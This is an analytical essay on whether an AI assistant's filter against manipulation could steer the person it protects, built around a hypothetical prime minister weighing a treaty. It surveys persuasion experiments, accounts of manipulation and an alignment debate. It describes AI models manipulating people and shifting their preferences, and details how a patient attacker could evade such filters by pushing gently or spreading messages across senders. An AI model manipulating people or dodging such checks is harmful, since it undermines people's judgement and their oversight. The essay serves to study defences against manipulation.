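# Can an AI assistant's protection against manipulation become a way to manipulate the person it protects?

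## What is a protective filter, and what is it meant to stop?

A protective filter is any function of an AI assistant that blocks, delays, ranks down, labels or rewrites someone's incoming messages because the assistant judges them manipulative. The manipulation might be a false identity, an invented deadline, or an argument that works by frightening the reader. The filter loosely resembles a spam filter, but it protects the user's beliefs and values rather than mostly their time and money.

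The principal is the person the assistant acts for. The developer is the organisation, usually a company, that trains the assistant or sets its standing instructions, which the principal may never see.

Suppose a prime minister has three weeks to decide whether to sign a treaty that would let her country and a rival inspect each other's missile sites. An association of arms manufacturers expects to lose orders, so it pays lobbyists to write against the treaty. A foreign intelligence service that wants the two countries to stay hostile writes under the name of an invented research institute. A retired weapons inspector, who has nothing to gain either way, thinks the annex on sites has a gap and writes to say so. Many people also write in favour, some of them honestly. Several thousand messages arrive, and she will read perhaps twenty.

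### One letter through the filter

In his letter, the inspector says the annex leaves out mobile launchers. He describes two inspections he led in which the other side moved equipment overnight, and he ends by warning her that families will die if she signs the current text.

The assistant reads the letter and identifies the sender, the claims and the request. It then has to estimate something, most obviously the sender's intent or the letter's effect. To estimate intent, it can check whether the man is who he says he is, whether anyone pays him, and whether the same wording appears in other letters. To estimate effect, it can compare what she would believe after reading the letter with what she would have believed without it. Suppose it puts the chance that she refuses to sign at 30% if she never sees the letter and at 45% if she does. The letter moves her 15 percentage points from the baseline.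 That number measures how strong the letter is, but not whether its strength comes from the mobile launchers or from the dead families, so the assistant also needs some rule about which ways of changing a mind are fair.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers one such rule. Rational persuasion gives a person facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The researchers chose eight cues they could count: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The inspector's letter is completely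 honest, yet it contains at least one of these cues, the appeal to fear.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's public summary of the same research, instead describes good persuasion as helping people make choices in their own interest and manipulation as tricking them into harmful ones. An assistant using this definition could not classify the letter until it had worked out whether refusing the treaty would be bad for the prime minister.

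After judging the letter, the assistant has several options, which differ considerably in what they let her notice. If it blocks the letter, she never learns that the inspector wrote. Delaying the letter until after the signing has the same result, although she will be on record as having received it. The assistant can also rank the letter 340th in a pile of which she reads twenty, show it to her under a label that warns of emotional pressure, or replace it with a summary ("a former official raises concerns about verification") that is true but leaves out the launchers. Or it can pass the letter on untouched.

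If the assistant treats this letter as manipulation, it has produced a false positive: an honest message that the filter takes for a manipulative one. Even a fairly accurate filter will produce a lot of them when honest messages outnumber the others. Say 1,000 messages arrive, 50 of them manipulative, and the filter catches 45 of those while wrongly flagging only 4% of the honest ones. That is 38 honest messages, so nearly half of the 83 it flags come from people like the inspector. (These figures are only an illustration. A leader in the middle of a treaty fight might attract a much higher share of manipulation, and then the ratio would look better.)

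### Why a leader might want one anyway

Political leaders have long had staff who screen their post. The case for a machine that screens for manipulation rests mainly on an increase in the supply of skilled persuasion. A lobbying firm or an intelligence service used to need a capable person for every long exchange with a target, but a language model can carry on as many exchanges as its operator will pay for.

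Researchers have now measured fairly well how effectively AI models persuade people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, meaning that the design and main analyses were fixed before data collection, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants a human or AI partner and did not tell them which they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

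The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary online workers. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the comparison group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by about 7.

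The source of this advantage matters more to the design of a filter than its size. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the model that beat them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the 13 conditions (R² = 0.89), while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with the feeling that the partner had lied (r = 0.05). The most effective persuasion in these experiments therefore seemed to consist of many factual claims made quickly, some of them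 false.

Akbulut and colleagues examined manipulation specifically, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, their employer's model. Participants formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them one way. For half of the participants who talked to it, the model had instructions to use manipulative cues. For the other half, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

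In the policy conversations, a second language model, acting as judge, found at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Since some manipulation appears without anyone asking for it, a filter may be useful even against senders who mean no harm. Both versions of the model changed more minds on policy questions than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while maligning an out-group and sowing doubt about a person's surroundings were associated with more, though these correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for the number of tests. The model did best on investments and worst on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's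 existing views.

Together, the two sets of results reveal a problem with the treaty filter. If it screens for the eight cues, it blocks the inspector, whose appeal to fear probably doesn't make him more persuasive, and lets through the calm forty-claim briefing from the nonexistent institute. Screening for messages with a large effect would instead block the people who argue best.

None of this shows that AI can durably change what people value. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rate the same positions again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. The follow-up was not preregistered, and it measured attitudes to particular policies, which are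 very different from a person's basic values.

These people were online participants who had agreed to chat with strangers. Unlike heads of government, they had no advisers to consult and little at stake. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. A prime minister might be harder to persuade, since her officials will check a claim about mobile launchers. But a sender might also put far more effort into persuading her than a single 14-minute chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The evidence roughly supports the claim that a capable sender with an AI model can shift attitudes on a policy for a while, more than skilled humans can, and that readers will not spot the false claims. A temporary shift could be enough for a leader who is close to undecided and has three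 weeks.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) raised this worry in 2018, before these experiments. They borrowed the idea of an adversarial example from machine learning, where it means an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it badly wrong. They suggested that human values have similar weak spots. A person's values may give sensible answers in familiar circumstances but nearly random ones outside them, and a system that searches for whatever the person likes or finds convincing could land on such a spot without anyone intending it. If someone asked it for moral advice in good faith, it might give an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. On this account, the assistant itself is a hazard to the principal, as are the people who write to her.

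The same writers also expected deliberate attacks, since in a world with many AI systems everyone has a reason to use their own to change other people's values. They thought the attacker had the easier job because an attack's success is easy to measure, for example by checking whether she refused to sign. The defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and it was unclear how anyone could test for that. The ratings taken before and after each chat in the persuasion experiments are the kind of measure an attacker would want. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded Hackenburg and colleagues, does not allow the release of most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how far each conversation moved someone could help train persuasion models.

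One crude defence is to cut off all outside contact. A person with simple, settled values could tell an assistant to block anything that might change those values, and would lose little. But this would not suit someone who is unsure of her values and hopes to improve them by listening to others, because she could no longer hear from them.

By 2021, alignment writers were describing a filter as part of the defense against manipulation. They imagined automated systems that would read a message first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intended, so that the recipient could decide whether to read it and how to respond. Senders would also put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that a manipulator the filter missed would still be penalized. People disputed from the start whether such a system could tell a patient manipulator from an honest correspondent.

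The objection that concerns the prime minister holds even if the filter is competent. Whoever decides what counts as manipulation decides which arguments can reach the principal. She wanted protection from a foreign service and an arms lobby, but she also got a rule, written or trained in by the developer, about whether a retired inspector may frighten her over mobile launchers. If that rule is biased, her decision on the treaty will be too, and she won't have read the letters that would show her the bias. A filter is captured if its verdicts serve someone other than the principal, even if nobody planned it. Hackenburg and colleagues point to a similar power held by companies that build persuasive models, which could tilt a contest by choosing which positions the models will argue for. A protective filter also gives the developer a say in which positions the principal hears.

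## Can manipulation be identified without a view of what the principal ought to believe?

A developer accused of deciding, through its filter, which arguments reach the prime minister can reply that manipulation is a matter of method, and that an assistant can recognise a dishonest method without having any opinion about the treaty. If that were right, the filter would give the developer fairly little power. Whether it is right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

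Suppose her pile also contains these three messages. An association of hospital doctors urges her to sign, and sends an accurate estimate that one missile on the capital would kill 200,000 people, along with a page about the burns wards. A senior member of her party writes that she has the best judgement of any leader of her generation, and that such a leader doesn't need a rival's inspectors to keep her country safe. The arms manufacturers write that under an earlier treaty inspectors found violations at 18 of the 20 sites they visited at short notice. This is true, but the inspectors made short-notice visits only where satellite pictures had already shown something odd. They found violations at 22 of all 400 sites, or 5.5%, compared with 90% of the sites they visited at short notice.

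### Three accounts and three messages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families. They define it as bypassing the target's reason, tricking her, or putting pressure on her that falls short of coercion. The first family must be split further, because an influence can bypass reason by escaping notice or by working through something other than reasons.

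| | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty estimate | No | Partly | Only if it makes her more afraid than the facts justify | No |
| Flattering letter | Probably not | Yes | Only if the praise is overblown | Slightly |
| Misleading statistic | Yes | No | Yes | No |

On the hidden-influence view, manipulation is influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The statistic qualifies because she can't see how the inspectors chose the 20 sites, although an official could find out in an afternoon, so this classification depends on what counts as "easily". She will notice that the doctors are frightening her and that the grandee is flattering her, so their influence doesn't qualify. But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure aren't hidden either, and most people call them manipulation.

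If manipulation is instead defined as non-rational influence, the verdicts on the grandee and the manufacturers swap. The statistic does give her a reason, though a bad one, while the burns wards mostly add fear. But graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs also add fear without new information, and they aren't obviously manipulative. One could count fitting emotions as part of reason, but then someone has to say which emotions are fitting. In the doctors' case, that depends on the treaty. If war is a serious risk and inspections would lower it, fear is a sensible response to the estimate. If war is very unlikely, or inspections wouldn't change the odds, the same page makes her more afraid than she should be. To tell which, the assistant would need its own estimate of the risk of war, which is much of what the two sides are arguing about.

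The trickery account has the same problem, since it defines manipulation as getting someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Its defenders also disagree about whose standard of "faulty" applies. Suppose the lobbyist never learned how the inspectors picked their sites and sincerely thinks 90% is typical. He counts as a manipulator if the standard is the truth, but not if it is his own beliefs.

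Checking for pressure requires the least opinion about the treaty, but it also detects very little. The doctors describe a terrible consequence without imposing it, and the grandee hints, at most, that he would think less of her.

Some philosophers give up on a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features that come in degrees, with no sharp boundary. A filter could score each message this way, but somebody would have to choose the score at which it acts. Anne Barnhill suggests naming the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is probably more useful to someone building a filter, because the prime minister can check the claim "this figure leaves out how the sites were chosen" much more easily than "this is manipulative".

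The misleading statistic also shows that the developer's reply is partly right. The inspection records settle whether 18 out of 20 is typical, and someone who hopes the treaty fails can accept the answer. Judging that message does require a view of what she ought to believe, but only about inspections. (Even here, 5.5% is the fair comparison only if all 400 sites mattered. If 300 were empty depots, it misleads in the other direction.)

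### What a filter can observe and what it has to assume

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper is about AI systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers meaning them to, but the same dimensions can be applied to a lobbyist's letter.

An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the person's beliefs, to the reward. Similarly, the filter can check who pays the writer of a letter and what he stands to gain. But to conclude that the letter is manipulative, it has to assume that people who would profit from changing the principal's mind do so unfairly. The arms manufacturers would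 profit, but they might still be right about the annex.

Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether the system plans how its behaviour will affect some objective. A filter might detect signs of planning, such as a sender trying several versions of a letter or switching from flattery to fear when the flattery gets no answer, but honest campaigners do this too. The formal definitions of intent require knowing what the sender believes and wants, which the filter would have to guess. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent even in AI systems. Without a requirement of intent, influence that is harmful by accident counts as manipulation.

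Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how something is trying to change her. The filter can check whether the letter names its sponsor. It could also ask the prime minister whether she noticed the attempt, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and being asked makes them more likely to say yes. The filter must also assume which facts she needs to know to count as aware, such as whether the sponsor's name is enough or she must also know that this was the most effective of forty drafts. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They hold that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, and someone who knows and doesn't accept it is being coerced. That seems too simple to me as a rule for a filter, since it would classify a nagging colleague as a coercer.

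Harm is the hardest criterion to apply. On one definition the paper reviews, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. The filter can't observe what she would have decided without the action, and it needs a ranking of outcomes, as it would under King's definition. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, would avoid this problem, but it would also make a tutoring program manipulative for changing a student's beliefs about algebra, which it must do to be useful.

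### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Perhaps the assistant could avoid ranking outcomes by measuring only how far an influence moves someone from her baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* for software that chooses what people see online, which can raise engagement by showing people what they like or by changing them so that they like what is easy to supply.

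The method represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item she picks as another list $x_t$, so that the item's value to her is the product $x_t \cdot u_t$. It then compares this with the item's value under "safe" preferences, meaning ones that the designers trust her to have reached without undue interference:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

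A large $D$ means that she values what she is getting mainly because the software has changed her.

The researchers tried two versions of "safe", the user's initial preferences and her "natural" preferences. Natural preferences would ideally be those of a user who could take in all available content and direct her own development. That is close to idealised deliberation, and nobody can observe it, so the researchers substituted the preferences she would develop if the software showed her items at random.

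In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences it induced, but −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. When the researchers added the initial and natural preferences to the training objective, the three scores became 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The new recommender lost some engagement but stayed much closer to what users would have wanted anyway. However, all the users were simulated, in an environment designed to reward changing their preferences, and the researchers say they can't guarantee similar results with real people.

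For the prime minister, the difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose the twenty messages her assistant picked raise the chance that she refuses to sign from 30% to 45%. Relative to her starting view, the assistant pushed her 15 points towards refusing. But if the arms manufacturers' campaign produced most of the pile, twenty random messages might have taken her to 55%. Relative to that baseline, the assistant pushed her 10 points towards signing. And if one message from each independent author would also have taken her to 45%, then relative to that baseline the assistant didn't push her at all.

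These numbers are invented, but better measurement would not determine which baseline to use. Using her starting view treats all learning as suspect. Using the random pile gives an organised campaign influence in proportion to its size, which is reasonable if 2,000 worried workers wrote the letters but not if a machine did. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the same problem for recommender systems. A user's views might "naturally" drift towards one political side or towards greater polarisation, and "no recommender" could mean random items, newest items first, or a competitor's product.

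They suggest asking people how they want to be influenced, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. I think asking beforehand is more promising, because the prime minister then sets the standard herself. She could say that she wants to be influenced by inspectors' evidence but not by the volume of letters. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, since successful manipulation would often produce it.

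### The valet's problem

But her instructions might be too vague to settle much. Stuart Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that an adviser in this position can't avoid steering. "Corrigibility" here means roughly helping a user while keeping the user in control. Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't get through all of them, so his valet could ruin one grandnephew's chances just by choosing which photos go on top.

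A representative selection seems much better, and asking the billionaire what he cares about seems better still. He says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? In another version, the billionaire wants to give to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, animals, or the billionaire's own community. Each fits the billionaire's vague values, but each would leave him with different values.

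Armstrong accepts that some methods are clearly bad, such as threats, tricks and slanted information, and that an AI system could learn to avoid them. But a system able to convince anyone of anything in one pleasant hour of conversation could avoid all these methods and still get the same result. He concludes that one has to judge the outcome by comparing what the person ends up valuing with some idealised version of what she should value. To do that, the AI would have to solve most of the problem of working out human values.

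Paul Christiano, whose proposal Armstrong was criticising, replied that the user can ask the system what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to get her to believe something, she can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions should either expose an inconsistency or force it to construct an elaborate set of lies, which is at least a clear failure. Armstrong answered that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers, as when the valet honestly says he is helping the billionaire write his will. Wei Dai described an assistant that is completely honest but gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument, and explains them so clearly that they convince the user. She could ask many questions, get honest answers and notice nothing wrong. Christiano conceded that the user might end up mistaken. He aimed to leave her no worse off than if she had reflected in the normal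 way, which is itself a baseline.

I think Armstrong is right that selection always has an influence, but the example doesn't quite support his stronger conclusion. We don't need to know which nephew deserves the money to tell that burying one nephew's photos is worse than choosing a cross-section. Armstrong allows that the adviser might only need to find a range of acceptable outcomes and stay within it. But when the adviser is choosing twenty messages from several thousand, that range could easily include both signing and refusing.

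### How often people and models agree

Trained people reading the same conversation agree only moderately on whether it contains manipulation, though they should mostly agree if manipulation were recognisable by its method. Agreement is usually measured by kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had students label 4,000 film dialogues as manipulative or not, with three students per dialogue. Kappa was 0.596, and all three students agreed on 2,915 dialogues, or 73%. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five annotators could choose among eleven manipulation methods and "non-manipulative", and kappa was 0.429. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters scored 17 conversations from 1 to 5 for manipulation. They gave the same score to only 35.3% of them, although their scores tended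 to be close (Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.61).

Annotators who disagree like this may lack information rather than hold different values. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) provides some support for that explanation. Its annotators had the full evidence when they labelled how speakers had manipulated information, and two people agreed on 83% of 100 samples (kappa 0.782). The task is different, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the case of the misleading statistic, where the inspection records settle most of the question.

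Language models don't obviously do better than people. The AI judge's scores in *The Hidden Puppet Master* had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings. In *CogManip* (2026), a study of 1,680 dialogues, the correlation was 0.459, even after the researchers corrected for annotators who habitually scored high or low. *CogManip* calls this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. I disagree, because a correlation of 0.459 means the human scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the judge's scores, and the tiny p-value shows only that the relationship isn't zero.

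Detectors can also err in either direction. Wang and colleagues found that, of 899 film dialogues that all three students had called non-manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 (35%) and Llama-2-13B flagged 879 (98%), often, it seems, because the models mistook rudeness for manipulation. These models are long out of date, and the researchers had preselected dialogues that looked suspicious, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for a current filter. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) found the opposite pattern with newer models, which flagged almost no benign assistants but missed 73% of the malicious ones on average. Scoring manipulation from 0 to 10 and flagging anything above a low threshold reduced the misses to 20%. This was a small hackathon study with simulated users, but it illustrates how much the error rate can depend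 on the threshold.

None of these datasets tests whether annotators who want the treaty signed and annotators who want it rejected would label the same letters as manipulative, which is what matters most for the treaty.

### How far the clear cases go

A defender of filters could accept all this and point to forgery, threats and false identity. The assistant can check whether the research institute behind a briefing exists without having a view on missile inspections, and supporters and opponents of the treaty should both want to know the answer. This reply seems basically correct, and it covers the foreign intelligence service, one of the senders she has most reason to fear.

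Some cases still require judgement. A scientist in the rival's missile programme might write under a false name because her own would get her killed. A union's threat to withdraw its support if the prime minister signs the treaty is ordinary politics, but a threat against her children is not. The assistant can identify a false name or a threat fairly objectively, but how it should respond depends on which pseudonyms and threats are acceptable. These disputes are narrower than the one about the treaty, and the prime minister could probably settle many of them with a few written rules.

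The bigger limitation is that clear cases cover only attackers who are clumsy or haven't yet adapted to the filter. They wouldn't cover any of the three messages from the doctors, the grandee and the manufacturers. In the experiments by Pi and colleagues, the detectors gave lower manipulation scores to malicious assistants that planned their approach in advance, and the simulated users complied with those assistants more often. The intelligence service could similarly register a real institute, hire a director who sincerely opposes the treaty, and have her sign letters that contain only true figures. The assistant would find no forgery, threat or false name, and would have to judge whether 18 out of 20 sites gives a fair picture.

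## Could a filter as capable as the attacker tell manipulation from honest argument?

The institute's letters contain no forgeries or false figures, but the intelligence service chose them because it expected them to work. If the prime minister's assistant can predict a letter's effect as well as the service can, perhaps it can detect the manipulation without finding a forgery. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who had already disagreed over Armstrong's valet, argued about this in 2021.

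Christiano's short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes AI systems taking over factories, finance and armies until nobody understands what they are doing. In response, Dai asked why the people in the story hadn't gone collectively insane much earlier, with nations and political factions aiming AI-written propaganda at each other. Christiano replied that the AI in the story was still good enough to protect people, so most never came into contact with hostile content. He compared the problem to computer security and said it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, but didn't seem especially hard in principle.

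### Predicting the speaker

Dai answered by describing a possible attack. He would tell his own assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, and make it as likely as possible that Christiano adopts some moral theory and spreads it to his friends, while trying to avoid being noticed. Dai asked how Christiano's filter would distinguish this from an ordinary friendship in which two people discuss ethics, and he requested an example of a sentence the filter might show its user.

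He then tried to design such a filter himself. It would model what an "uncompromised" Dai might say if no AI-powered attack had reached him, and flag anything at or beyond the edge of that range. Since people also change their minds by thinking and by talking to other uncompromised people, the model would have to predict those changes too.

Suppose the deputy foreign minister has defended nuclear deterrence for twenty years. Over one summer she comes to believe that threatening to kill civilians is wrong even if nobody ever carries out the threat, and she wants to write to the prime minister about it before the treaty decision. From outside, her change of mind looks much like the result of successful manipulation. In Dai's scenario, her own assistant would warn her that sending the letter makes the prime minister's assistant more likely to block her, now or later, and ask whether she still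 wants to send it. After that warning, she might well keep her new opinion to herself.

Dai concluded that moral progress would then depend more on what filters expect and let pass than on what people actually think. The effect could also feed on itself. Say that among 1,000 people who write to the prime minister each year, 20 sincerely change their minds about something important and attackers compromise another 5. A filter that sees only the change flags all 25 and is right about 20% of them. If half of the sincere converts learn to keep quiet, the filter flags 15 people the next year and is right about 33%. If half of the remainder fall silent too, it is right about 50%. Its accuracy improves because honest people have stopped writing, yet the improvement would look like a reason to trust it. (These numbers are invented, and the loop requires attackers to mind being blocked less than honest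 people do, which seems likely.)

In Dai's worst case, an early model is wrong, and the people discussing how to fix it can't tell whether a colleague who proposes a change wants a better model or is using the discussion to attack them. The early mistake could then become permanent. Dai also thought the model would be very hard to build. He cited his 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, where he had considered using machine learning to replicate the path along which human thinking develops. Metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophical reasoning works and which kinds lead to true conclusions.

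This argument is too strong for one prime minister with one filter, because she can switch the filter off for an evening and invite the deputy minister to dinner. The failure would be permanent only if most people relied on similar filters and distrusted whatever reached them by other routes.

### Judging the message

Christiano said he was imagining a different kind of filter. Filtering was also less than half of his plan, which relied on reputation and legal liability too. When a filter does judge a message, he wanted it to assess the message's effects directly instead of guessing whether its author is malicious or compromised. The deputy minister's twenty years of support for deterrence would then matter much less than whether the prime minister should expect to be worse off, by her own standards, after reading the letter.

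The assistant's next step would depend on the problem it finds. If the letter makes a false claim, or a true one from which she will predictably infer something false, Christiano's ideal remedy is to explain the possible error. Below the arms manufacturers' letter, the assistant could write that inspectors chose those 20 sites because satellite pictures looked odd, and that they found violations at 5.5% of all 400 sites. If the letter contains a threat, the assistant would help her apply her preferred policy on threats. The note about the inspections is the kind of sentence Dai had asked for, although Christiano suspected that Dai had harder cases in mind.

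An explanation has a large advantage over a block because the prime minister can check it and disagree, but only if she can follow it. In Christiano's story, watchdog AIs at first explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people respond. Later, people can't tell real warnings from bogus ones, because a system trained to find something frightening will always find something. The more sceptical auditors always report a problem they can't demonstrate in terms a human would understand.

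Christiano's main claim was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. This is clearest when the attacker writes many drafts and sends the one he expects to work best. To choose, he must predict each draft's effect on the prime minister. An equally skilled defender who reads the chosen draft will make the same prediction, and has only one letter to assess. Alignment writers had thought in 2018 that attackers had the easier job because they could measure success. On Christiano's account, an equally skilled defender can also estimate how well a message will work.

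Christiano allowed that the argument becomes fuzzier if the defender can't tell deliberation from manipulation. If idealised deliberation is something a person does alone, the assistant can at least talk about how far a letter takes her from it. But he thought it is more accurately a collective activity, in which other people's arguments are supposed to change her mind.

### The simple case

Dai asked how an assistant would compute the distance between a person's judgement and idealised deliberation. Christiano answered with a simplified case that has three quantities:

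- $X$ is the judgement that the prime minister would reach through idealised deliberation.
- $X'$ is the judgement that she actually reaches, with the advisers, letters and deadlines she has.
- $X''$ is the assistant's best estimate of $X$ after it observes $X'$. The assistant acts on $X''$.

An attacker sends a message $M$ to distort $X'$, hoping that $X''$ will follow.

Suppose the judgement is a rating, from 0 to 100, of how strong the case is for refusing the treaty. The intelligence service expects the prime minister to say 30 without its letter and 45 with it. The assistant has all the service's information, so it makes the same prediction. If she reads the letter and says 45, the assistant treats her answer as it would have treated a 30 without the letter, so the letter has moved her by 15 points without changing the assistant's estimate. If she says 55, the assistant treats that roughly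 like a 40 without the letter.

Christiano called the general result easy to derive, and it does follow in one line. Let $A$ be what the attacker knows and $D$ what the assistant knows, where $D$ includes all of $A$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X'' \mid A, M] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid D, X', M] \mid A, M\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid A, M] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid A]$$

The first step holds because $X''$ is the assistant's expectation of $X$ given everything it has seen. The second holds because the attacker's best prediction of a better-informed estimate is his own estimate. The last holds because the prime minister's conclusion under ideal conditions doesn't depend on which letter the attacker sends. He should therefore expect the same $X''$ whatever he writes. The estimate can still move, but he can't predict which way. If he could predict a rise, the assistant would know enough to have raised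 its estimate already.

The letter can still do damage. If its effect on the prime minister might be anything from 5 to 25 points, the assistant can't subtract it exactly, and her stated judgement becomes a worse guide to what she would think under ideal conditions. Christiano pointed out that the assistant would know this, which gives it a reason to warn her before she reads the letter.

He conceded three complications. Nobody has defined the real idealised process. Deferring to a user, as an assistant does, is quite different from treating her judgement as evidence. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about $X$, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

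For the prime minister, the problem of deference is probably the most serious. The proof protects the assistant's estimate, but she decides whether to sign using her own judgement. To protect the treaty decision, the assistant would have to act on 30 when she says 45, or talk her back down to 30. The first would overrule an elected leader because a machine thinks someone has manipulated her, and the second is the kind of influence she wanted a filter to catch. The assistant could instead tell her that the letter would probably move her by 15 points and leave the correction to her. That seems much more acceptable, but the guarantee would no longer apply, because she might correct too much or too little.

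### Ten drafts for every letter

The assumption that the assistant knows everything the attacker knows is also very strong. For example, only the attacker has seen the drafts he threw away. Christiano considered this case too, with an attacker who samples a few things that a person might plausibly say and sends whichever pushes hardest towards his conclusion. Each message would be unremarkable by itself, but the errors build up because he always selects in the same direction.

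Suppose the service writes ten natural drafts and scores each by how hard it would push the prime minister towards refusing. On this scale, honest letters follow a standard normal distribution, so their average is 0 and about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. The strongest of ten drafts scores 1.54 on average. About 6% of honest letters push at least that hard, or about 180 in a pile of 3,000, so one such letter doesn't prove manipulation.

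But if the service does this for ten letters in a row, their average will also be around 1.54. The average of ten honest letters has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so the service's average is nearly five standard errors above zero. An honest correspondent would reach that average by chance about once in two million times. The assistant can therefore become very suspicious without seeing any discarded drafts. Christiano expected roughly this. He thought that after a few instances the defender would notice that errors tend to push one way, and would treat further messages in that direction as particularly harmful.

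An attacker who anticipates the test can push more gently. The table shows three attackers who choose from different numbers of drafts, and how far each gets before his average is three standard errors above zero.

| Drafts per letter | Average push per letter | Honest letters that push as hard | Letters before the alarm | Total push by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% | 29 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6% | 4 | 6.2 |
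| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% | 2 | 5.0 |

An attacker who pushes more gently can achieve more in total before being detected. If each letter pushes by $m$, the alarm goes off after about $9/m^2$ letters, when the total push is about $9/m$, so halving the push per letter doubles the total. This favours the patient attacker Dai described, provided the effects last and add up. They may not, since the effect of a single conversation mostly faded in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who leave open whether repeated conversations compound it.

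The service could also spread the 29 letters across 29 senders, none of whom would write often enough to set off the alarm. To catch that, the assistant would have to pool all the letters about the treaty and test whether they lean towards refusing.

### When the honest letters lean one way

Honest letters may lean towards refusing as well. Suppose the annex really is badly flawed, so that honest letters score 1 on average instead of 0, with the same spread. The retired inspector's ten ordinary letters average about 1. That is 3.2 standard errors above zero, so a filter built for a balanced debate flags him. The rival government, which wants the treaty signed as it stands, writes ten drafts of each letter and sends the one that pushes hardest towards signing. Choosing this way lowers its average by 1.54, to −0.54, which is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so its letters pass.

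Measuring from the correct average would fix this. The inspector would look normal, and the rival government would be nearly five standard errors below the honest average. But to know that the average is 1, the assistant must know how strong the honest case against the treaty is, which is much of what the prime minister is trying to find out. It can't safely calculate the average from the letters it receives, because the manipulators wrote some of them.

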